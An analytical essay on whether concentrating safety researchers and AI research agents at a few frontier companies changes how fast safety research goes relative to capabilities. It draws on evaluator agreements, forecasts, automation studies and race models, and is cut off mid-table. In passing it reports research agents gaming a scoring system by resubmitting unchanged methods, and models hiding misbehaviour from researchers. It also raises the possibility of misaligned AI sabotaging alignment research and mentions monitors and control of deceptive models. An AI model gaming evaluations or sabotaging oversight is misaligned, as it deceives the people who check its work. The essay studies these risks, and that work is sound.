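Safety researchers might not have to join an AI company to get access to its models. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. If outsiders can get that access, the safety field could stay dispersed and still study the best models.

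In October, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with an agreement covering Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations' assessors may see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including versions of models from during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people there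 for four months, equivalent to two years of one person's work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Other critics give details in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally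 confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These limits restrict the unplanned conversations that studies of proximity suggest are valuable. An assessor who may read the company's source code but needs permission to talk to its staff gets the company's data without much of its know-how.

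Employees may also have become more careful about talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes that, but colleagues who have heard the story may still decide not to answer an evaluator's question.

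The visitors' task is also narrower than research, because they check whether a model or a safeguard does what the company believes it does. Developing a new way to train models to be honest may take years of experiments at the company's expense, and none of the published terms provide for that. Goodfire's arrangement comes closest, because its interpretability researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. But Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and a company that can debug its training runs better can probably also train more capable models.

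So far, working as embedded evaluators can give safety researchers some of what they would gain by joining a frontier company, mostly for testing. The first visits have barely begun, and Anthropic's agreement with METR may turn out to be more generous. Financial ties could make such arrangements less independent. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group, to do similar work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess.

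### Do alignment researchers build on one another's work?

Contact between researchers produces spillovers only when one person's discovery bears on another's problem. The researcher who proposed the toy model of serial work argued in 2023 that in alignment it often doesn't. On this view, the range of possible approaches is vast, and few people have an intuition good enough to follow. Each new person who does tends to set off in a new direction, so their efforts don't build on each other.

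The author illustrated this with an extreme case in which every such researcher's approach would work, but only after 30 years of study. The field would then finish 30 years after the first person started, whether it had one researcher or a thousand.

One reply was that most approaches will probably fail, and nobody knows which until someone has tried them. In that case, extra researchers help a great deal. If each researcher tries a different approach, and each approach independently has a 5% chance of working, one researcher has a 5% chance of success, ten have a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty have a 92% chance.

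More people also help if some approaches are quicker than others. Suppose every approach works but takes anywhere from 20 to 40 years, with all lengths equally likely. On average, a single researcher needs 30 years, while the first of ten researchers trying different approaches finishes in about 22. The claim that extra people don't shorten the wait therefore depends heavily on assuming that every approach takes equally long. *The Novelty Bottleneck* discusses a similar point about computers, known as Gustafson's law. Extra processors may not finish a fixed problem much sooner, but they let people take on more problems in the same time.

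This reply is a good argument for having more alignment researchers, but not for putting them together. Fifty people following fifty separate intuitions have the same 92% chance of success in one building as in fifty towns. Gathering them could lower that chance if they persuade one another to pursue ten approaches instead of fifty. The person who replied also thought that many researchers had their own ideas but believed they had to fit into someone else's agenda to get paid. A field with a few large employers would probably strengthen that belief. For this kind of research, both sides of the argument imply a spillover elasticity close to zero.

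#### Work that accumulates

Most safety research is not like this. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, lists the few people its authors knew to be working directly on aligning AI systems far more capable than humans: the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. According to the post, most of the safety community does indirect work, such as testing capabilities, assessing risks and studying how models misbehave.

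One commenter thought this overstated the case and put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred. That count includes people who study how to supervise models on difficult tasks, what models learn from training beyond what their trainers intended, and what goes on inside them. The commenter expects many of these researchers' methods and lessons to remain important as systems become more powerful. This work does accumulate, as when one team trains a model to deceive, a second uses it to test a lie detector, and a third finds out why the detector fails. Each team can build on the previous team's work, and can start sooner if the teams work close together.

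Others in the discussion doubted that studying current systems teaches researchers much about far more capable ones. They argued that researchers trying to align today's models will be drawn to whatever works now, and that some of those methods may work only because the models are still weak. If so, a concentrated group could make rapid progress that later turns out to be of little use.

The participants also disagreed, much as people did over the toy model, about whether alignment will resemble theoretical physics or engineering. One added that trial and error is a poor plan if the first serious error kills everyone. Concentrating researchers should help alignment about as much as it helps capability research if alignment resembles engineering, but not much if it resembles theoretical physics.

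For work that accumulates, groups of moderate size may do best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 copies of an AI model into teams of different sizes, with the same total budget. Medium-sized teams did better than either a hundred agents working alone or one team of a hundred. Agents working alone soon ran out of improvements, and the first 20 brought 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 0.64% if the agents worked alone and by 1.27% if they worked in teams. As in the earlier experiments, copies of one model probably run out of new ideas sooner than people would.

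Capability research seems to accumulate more than alignment theory does. Thousands of people can improve different parts of one training process, and the next model combines their improvements. Capability research therefore probably has a higher spillover elasticity than theoretical alignment work, though perhaps not higher than empirical safety work. This judgement is based on how researchers describe their own fields, and nobody has tested it.

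### When safety methods improve the product

Human feedback training shows how safety research can speed up capability research. People compare a model's answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. A common formula for the prediction is

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

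Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The trainers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

This procedure works the same way regardless of why people preferred an answer. In the same week, a company can use the same staff to make a model safer, by rewarding honesty and the refusal of dangerous requests, and to make it a better product, by rewarding working code and clear summaries.

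People disagree about how much this sped up capability research. One side argues that human feedback let OpenAI turn a strange text predictor into a product ordinary people found useful, and that its success brought in money and rivals, which sped up everything else. Sceptics reply that companies could have got much of the same benefit by training models on good answers written by people, and that someone would soon have adopted the method anyway because it is useful. The two sides mostly disagree about how much sooner the method arrived because safety researchers developed it. Two years would be a large loss of time and three months a small one, but nobody can observe what would have happened without those researchers.

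A more general argument against worrying about leakage is based on headcounts. One participant in a debate about whether to publish safety research guessed that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety. If so, moving every safety researcher to capability research would speed it up by less than 10%, assuming they were equally good at it. They should contribute even less to capabilities as a by-product of their safety work. But if they stopped publishing and worked half as fast as a result, safety research would slow by half.

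The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much leakage would cancel the benefits of concentration. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, and each safety researcher working outside the companies contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. If the safety researchers then join frontier companies and become 17% more productive, safety work would slow relative to capabilities only if each of them began contributing more than 1.8 times as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does. A method as useful as human feedback might have that effect for a while, but most safety research surely doesn't.

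Leakage is more worrying if safety depends on long chains of steps. In the toy model, a 4% speed-up of capability research uses up the spare year if the chains don't speed up too. Leakage would cause that speed-up if each safety researcher contributed just half as much to capabilities as a capability researcher does, which is much easier to imagine.

Leakage therefore favours capability research, especially when safety researchers work in the same organisation as product teams. Researchers who share an office in the same city as rival companies can at least choose what to tell those companies. The human feedback case proves that a large leak can happen, but it can't show how often, since people discuss it because it was so successful.

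### Anthropic or Google DeepMind?

Around 2024, the alignment researcher Mark Xu suggested in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that too few of the safety researchers joining frontier companies were choosing Google DeepMind. DeepMind has plenty of talent and its owner has its own computers, so it could well build the most capable models and would then need a strong safety team. Anthropic rented its computing power and could be in trouble if a supplier decided to compete with it. Xu thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, which could attract more people than would be best for the world. He had also heard that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence.

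Anthropic employed a little under a third of the safety staff in the Glass.ai estimate. Whether that share is too large depends on what researchers can achieve at each company.

Several people defended the concentration at Anthropic. One argued that having many strong safety researchers in one place might bring compounding returns, since they can learn from one another and give good feedback. The same person guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams more computing power per researcher, and thought a smaller, less bureaucratic company would be easier to influence. Another thought DeepMind's culture was beyond fixing, and preferred to try for at least one company that handled safety properly. Others replied that published research is useful wherever it comes from, and that people underrated DeepMind's record, including on international coordination. Some who recommended DeepMind worked there,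 so they knew it well but also had a reason to recruit.

The argument about compounding returns is a fairly strong claim about the spillover elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.0676, moving from a team of 50 to a team of 100 makes a researcher 5% more productive. A modest difference in how the two companies would use the research could easily outweigh that gain.

#### A chain or a stack of layers

One participant said the answer depends on whether safety at a company is an "O-ring process" or a "swiss-cheese process". In an O-ring process, every part has to work, so the weakest one can ruin the whole. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a swiss-cheese process, safeguards overlap like slices of cheese. Each has holes, but an accident gets through only if the holes in all of them line up.

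An example with invented numbers shows what this implies for where people should work. Two companies have five safeguards each. Four of them work independently of one another, each 90% of the time at the stronger company and 60% at the weaker one. The fifth works 50% of the time at both, and a new team could raise that to 80% at one of them. The table shows each company's chance of staying safe with and without the team.

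| | Stronger company | Weaker company |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: all five must work | 33% → 52% | 6% → 10% |
| Layers: one working safeguard is enough | 99.995% → 99.998% | 98.7% → 99.5% |

If safety depends on every measure working, the team achieves about five times as much at the stronger company, where the other measures are more likely to work. This favors concentrating researchers. If one working measure is enough, the team achieves about 250 times as much at the weaker company, because the stronger one hardly needs another measure, and spreading researchers out is better.

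This treats the companies separately, but if a disaster at either one would harm everybody, both have to stay safe. In the chain version, the chance that both stay safe is about 2.1% without the team and 3.4% with it, wherever the team goes, so there is no longer a reason to prefer the stronger company. In the layered version, the weaker company is still the better choice. Concentrating people at the strongest company makes most sense if one safe company is enough, perhaps because it gets there first and can protect everyone else. The person who hoped for at least one good company may have had something like this in mind. Whether one safe company could protect the rest depends on how the companies compete.

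Real companies have both kinds of safeguard. Several monitors that watch the same AI agent are layers. But the release decision is a link in a chain, because the monitors don't help if the managers who make that decision ignore them all. Technical researchers can add layers almost anywhere, but they may be unable to fix bad decisions by managers. That may be why the participant who drew the distinction thought that people who see safety as a chain should be less keen to work at a frontier company.

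#### The case against joining either

Xu thought the choice between the two companies mattered less than whether to join a frontier company at all. He warned that after an AI disaster short of extinction, the public might see former employees as corrupted, much as some people distrust anyone who has worked for an oil company. Another participant pointed out that several people had left frontier companies for respected jobs in government and non-profits. Xu answered that he was worried about how people might see them later.

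Remmelt Ellen goes much further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. He doubts that safety researchers can ever catch up while engineers in the same company keep making the systems more complicated. He argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help the company sell them, and that findings about dangerous capabilities may inspire colleagues to build more such capabilities. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to other work. Long hours among people who all depend on the same employer make it hard to see the risks clearly. A visible safety team also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians.

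The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which Ellen had criticised for advertising jobs at these companies, disagreed. It thinks such a job, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some people, but advises enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Another person replied that the companies may build extremely capable AI whether or not safety-minded people join them, and that if such people stay away, others who care less about the danger will take the jobs and shift the company's shared beliefs towards their own.

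The weakness of that reply is that if someone almost as good would have taken the job, the newcomer adds little to the company's safety research as well as little to its capabilities. The two people may still differ in their beliefs, but that matters only if employees can influence the company's decisions. The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a reason to doubt that they can, though people who don't work at the company have no say in its decisions.

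The reply is right that a single researcher who refuses a job changes very little, but it applies less well to a whole field. Ellen is asking what would happen if career advisers and the safety community refused together, in which case the companies might lose recruits and some of their reputation. A funder deciding whether to support fifty safety researchers inside or outside the companies is in a similar position, because a company may not have fifty equally good replacements.

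Ellen's objections are strongest for research that a frontier company would pay for anyway because it improves the product. They are weaker for work that needs the company's models but does little for its sales, such as testing whether its monitors would catch a model that was trying to deceive them. A safety researcher inside the company can choose between these two kinds of work only if managers allow it.

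## When AI systems in a few companies do the research

Research usually becomes concentrated when people change employers or move to another city. AI systems that do research can concentrate it without anyone doing either, because a company with a capable model and enough chips can run thousands of copies at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is nearly six for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. An agent isn't equivalent to a researcher, but agents now do work that would otherwise have needed people, and headcounts don't include them.

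The company also chooses what the copies work on. It could take a year to persuade a hundred engineers to take up interpretability, but the company can reassign a thousand agents by giving them new instructions. The relative speed of safety and capability research then depends more on the decisions of a few managers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that if companies need far fewer human researchers, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop dangerous capabilities. Safety groups elsewhere can rent the models that companies sell, but few could pay for thousands of copies.

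Automation can change relative speed much more than moving people can, because it adds labour, while moving people only makes existing labour slightly more productive. With the invented λ values used earlier (3/4 for capability research and 1/2 for safety research), concentrating researchers tenfold lowered relative speed by 4%. If agents increase the labour in both fields tenfold, capability research goes 5.6 times as fast and safety research 3.2 times as fast, so relative speed falls by 44%. Trammell's ceiling on parallel work would reduce both gains, and a shortage of chips for experiments would probably reduce the gain in capability research more than the gain in safety research.

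### A forecast for ten research areas

One forecaster tried to predict where automation will first speed up AI research. The forecast covers five safety areas: interpretability, alignment theory, supervising systems whose work is hard to judge, controlling models that may be misaligned, and testing for dangerous capabilities. It also covers five capability areas: pre-training algorithms, post-training methods, data generation, the software that lets a model act as an agent, and the efficiency of training and running models.

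The forecaster scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher score meaning that AI should speed the area up sooner. They spent about a week on the project and combined their own judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving their own more weight. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety research and 6.45 for capability research. The forecaster concludes that most capability areas will become ten times faster before most safety areas do.

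| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Contribution to capability's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Progress limited by labour, not chips | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine work more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
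| Existing papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

The last three columns are calculated from the forecast's scores. Feedback accounts for almost all of capability research's lead. Without that factor, the averages are 5.94 for safety and 6.02 for capability research. Without the factor for chips, they are 4.03 and 7.27. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the judgements about feedback, which widen the lead, and about chips, which narrow it.

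Moderate changes to the weights don't change the ranking. Halving the weight on feedback still leaves capability research ahead by 0.76. But the scores are one person's estimates of how easily AI could speed up each area, not measurements of speed, and they don't account for how well the work divides among many agents. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Three of the safety areas (interpretability, control and dangerous capability tests) score higher than pre-training algorithms, which need enormous amounts of computing. Alignment theory has the lowest score, 4.04.

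#### Will capability research need longer tasks?

One commenter thought the forecast had misjudged the length of tasks. Future AI systems may do well at tasks that take hours and fail at tasks that take months. To improve such a system, researchers have to measure its performance on long tasks, so each experiment takes longer. They can try to speed up the tests or find a quicker substitute, but either takes work.

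The commenter argued that safety researchers already rely on substitute tests. They could never use the most direct test of whether a powerful AI system would seize control, which is to give it the chance. Many of the substitutes are short.

The forecaster deferred to the commenter's knowledge of the field but asked whether the argument applied to all capability research. The commenter said it didn't, because researchers who make a model cheaper to run don't need to measure new abilities, and those who work on pre-training can use how well the model predicts text as a good, easy measure. The commenter also decided that the problem belonged under feedback, not task length.

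That makes the objection more important, because capability research gets its lead from feedback. If the feedback scores for post-training, data generation and agent software fell to the safety average, the lead would halve to 0.62. It would disappear only if other scores changed too.

The same commenter questioned the factor for sabotage. A misaligned AI system might deliberately do bad alignment research, but nobody knows whether systems with roughly human ability will be misaligned in this way. If they aren't, the commenter thought, alignment research could well keep pace with capability research. The forecaster had already halved the factor's weight because of this uncertainty, and removing the factor altogether leaves a lead of 0.94.

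The forecaster suggests that companies let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capability researchers get it, and commit a share of their computing power to automated safety research. Both measures would take advantage of concentration, since one company could adopt them for all its agents at once.

### Measuring the effect of automation

Chan and colleagues also think safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. Researchers may believe they have fixed a model's misbehaviour when they have only taught the model to hide it. More AI agents would then produce more apparent successes without making the model safer.

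Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight. Three could be used to compare safety research directly with capability research. The one that needs the fewest resources is to test AI systems on tasks typical of each field and see where they improve faster. Developers already publish many such tests, but most concern software engineering, and Chan and colleagues want more tests that resemble safety research. Test tasks also tend to have clearer goals than real research.

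Another option is a controlled experiment in which people, AI systems, and people working with AI systems all attempt the same tasks. This gives better evidence of what AI adds, but skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on which tasks the experimenters choose. The third option is to ask employees how much AI speeds up their work and compare the safety team's answers with the pre-training team's. A company could start such a survey almost immediately, but people often misjudge their own productivity and may stop counting tasks that AI has taken over completely.

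The other, less direct measures include the number of researchers on each team, how a company divides its computing power, how often AI-generated work contains errors, and how large a part AI plays in decisions such as launching a training run. Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

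*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the information now available to outsiders as coming almost entirely from companies' patchy, voluntary releases.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

The most detailed release so far, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how the company does each kind of work, and a separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it.

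The ratings use an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading is level 4, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 (the AI does large parts of a task under close direction) or above, and none was at level 5.

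These figures come from the company itself, and its own model made the ratings. They also measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while a few slow steps still limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become such a step at Anthropic, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

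The 26% covers safety and capability work together, but Anthropic separated them when it measured computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing that AI agents directed. If the agents' computing is part of the total, agents directed about twice as large a share of the computing for safety work as of the rest. Automated research at Anthropic therefore seems to focus somewhat more on safety than the company's other research does.

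That is weak evidence that automation raises relative speed. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training large frontier models. A few big training runs directed by people could therefore produce the same pattern, even if agents contributed equally to both fields. The figures also cover only one week.

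For a sense of scale, if the 30,000 agents divided their efforts in the same way as the computing, about 3,600 worked on safety and 26,400 on other things. That is almost six times as many agents on safety as the roughly 620 full-time technical safety researchers counted in September 2025. Even if each agent contributes only a small fraction of what a person does, one company's decision about how to use its agents could matter as much as the career choices of most people in the safety field.

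#### An outside check on capability progress

METR has since examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration.

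Outsiders can't fully check this either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Still, Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires capability progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

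Nobody has published a matching estimate for safety. If capability research went twice as fast from the start of the toy model described earlier, the 26 years until advanced AI would shrink to 13. The 25-year chains of safety research would then have to run almost twice as fast to finish in time. So it matters a great deal whether AI can help with the slow, conceptual parts of safety work, and the share of code or computing that agents handle is very weak evidence of whether it can.

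The acceleration is also hard to see without access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which are more capable than the ones it sells. Outside safety researchers therefore work with weaker AI assistants than the company's capability researchers do. This disadvantage is new, and outside researchers would still have it if they moved to San Francisco.

### Correcting known alignment failures

AI agents can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

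For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, retrained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. It then posted the result where the other four could see it and tried again. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on each of several tests:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

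Here n is the number of tests and each c is the share of the gap closed on one of them. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third scores zero, although its simple average is 40%. This stops agents from earning a high score by doing well on a few tests and ignoring the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

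The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to be lucky, while the people got one attempt and could not revise it. But five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $130, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour cost $1,200.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score in an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This experiment matters more for safety because companies hope to use today's models to align their successors. Outsiders can't repeat it, however, because Anthropic hasn't released the early version.

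Chen and Kirchner list affiliations with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so these results also come partly from a company studying its own models, though the code and tests for the main experiment are public. The agents worked only on safety tasks and did not attempt comparable capability tasks, so the study can't show which field they would speed up more.

Chen and colleagues suspect that capability would improve faster than alignment, because they think feedback is easier to get in capability research. They chose faults that researchers could already measure, but nobody can score progress on a fault that hasn't been discovered. Some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days, which would make each alignment experiment slow. The commenter on the ten-area forecast had predicted that long tasks would mainly slow capability research. Both predictions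 could be right, in which case long tasks would slow both fields and have little effect on their relative speed.

Agents can also exploit the scoring. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), usually by an agent that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the study's best reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

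### Open-ended questions

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. The agents, again based on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and extra money for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

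Human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. Both used less than half of their budget for running the model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a different approach.

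Most of the team work at universities or the UK AI Security Institute, so this is not a company's report about itself. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. More capable models have come out since and may do better.

The experiment wasn't designed to compare safety with capability research. One paper was about whether people can control the personas a language model adopts, which is closer to safety. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. We can't conclude anything from a one-point difference between them.

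The result's implications for relative speed depend on how much of each field consists of open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires such research and how much consists of improving known scores. If capability research is mostly about improving known scores and alignment research is mostly open-ended, agents like these would lower relative speed even if a company gave both fields the same number of agents. Safety researchers can partly counter this by making more of their problems measurable, as the forecaster recommends. For example, they can train models to misbehave in known ways so that agents can practise finding and correcting the fault.

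Running thousands of copies of one model could also narrow research more than gathering people does. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, and 95% of the methods for reducing power seeking used another. If every copy also tends to drop an ambitious idea after one small experiment, they could all abandon a good approach without testing it properly.

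A company can instruct its agents to try more original ideas. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents' best methods became more original than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the main tests. In separate audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

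## One laboratory or several

A merger of two frontier companies brings their researchers together and removes a competitor. Having one less competitor can change how fast the merged company wants to go, whatever the merger does to productivity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. That risk is smaller when there are fewer rivals.

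### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

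A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams have the same safety level, and one considers lowering its level slightly. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The team stops cutting when s × e/μ equals 1/n, which gives

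s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. If μ and e are both 1, four teams each choose a safety level of 25%, and a disaster follows 75% of the time. Merging them into two teams lowers that to 50%. A single team has nobody to outrun, so it can be completely safe at no cost.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows the chance of disaster in this case at an enmity of 0.5.

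| Importance of capability (μ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 56% | 72% |
| High (5) | 3% | 1.3% |

Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging groups to merge, and think splitting them would help only in very specific situations. But their model covers precautions and doesn't include a separate field of safety research that progresses over time. It suggests how much safety a company will accept, but can't be used to compare the speed of capability progress with that of safety research.

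In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. That would be an argument against putting rival companies in the same city, where engineers soon learn how far along their competitors are.

A newer model supports the opposite conclusion. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up, slow down or pause capabilities work at any time, while safety advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of safety. If that risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety to catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

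Secrecy makes waiting harder to sustain in this model. A company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Teams in the older model choose once and can't react, so news about a rival only shows them how close the contest is. Real companies react, which makes the newer model more convincing on this point.

If safety progress speeds up relative to capabilities, companies could also become more willing to slow down, because faster safety progress makes waiting easier to sustain. But both may still race even if safety moves almost as fast as capabilities can. In a related model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies race until disaster strikes if they have too little confidence in each other's rationality.

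### Four laboratories pool their computers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantitatively models a race between several laboratories. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at one laboratory ruins them all, and arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize.

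Slower research leaves more time for safety research, so each month of delay lowers the total risk by some amount. A racing laboratory accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Under a rule that set the same research share for every laboratory, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a risk reduction of only r. A laboratory choosing for itself requires a larger reduction because it counts only its own share of the risk it adds and hopes to take the prize from its rivals. With three laboratories, the threshold is 8.3% for a laboratory choosing for itself and 0.25% under the common rule.

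Three racing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. Two racing laboratories take about 28 months, and four take 14.6 months.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would use half their computing power for capability research, so the model can't show that real companies race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, racing adds 21 percentage points of risk rather than 69.

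Gan also assumes that the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. In the model each laboratory keeps its own computers, but if the same assumption held after a merger, four equal laboratories that pooled their computers would do capability research twice as fast as each did alone.

The next table applies this to four laboratories. In the model, safety knowledge grows by the same amount every month, so relative speed rises in proportion to the length of the race. The first row gives Gan's result, and the other rows follow from the model's equations.

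| | Length of the race | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
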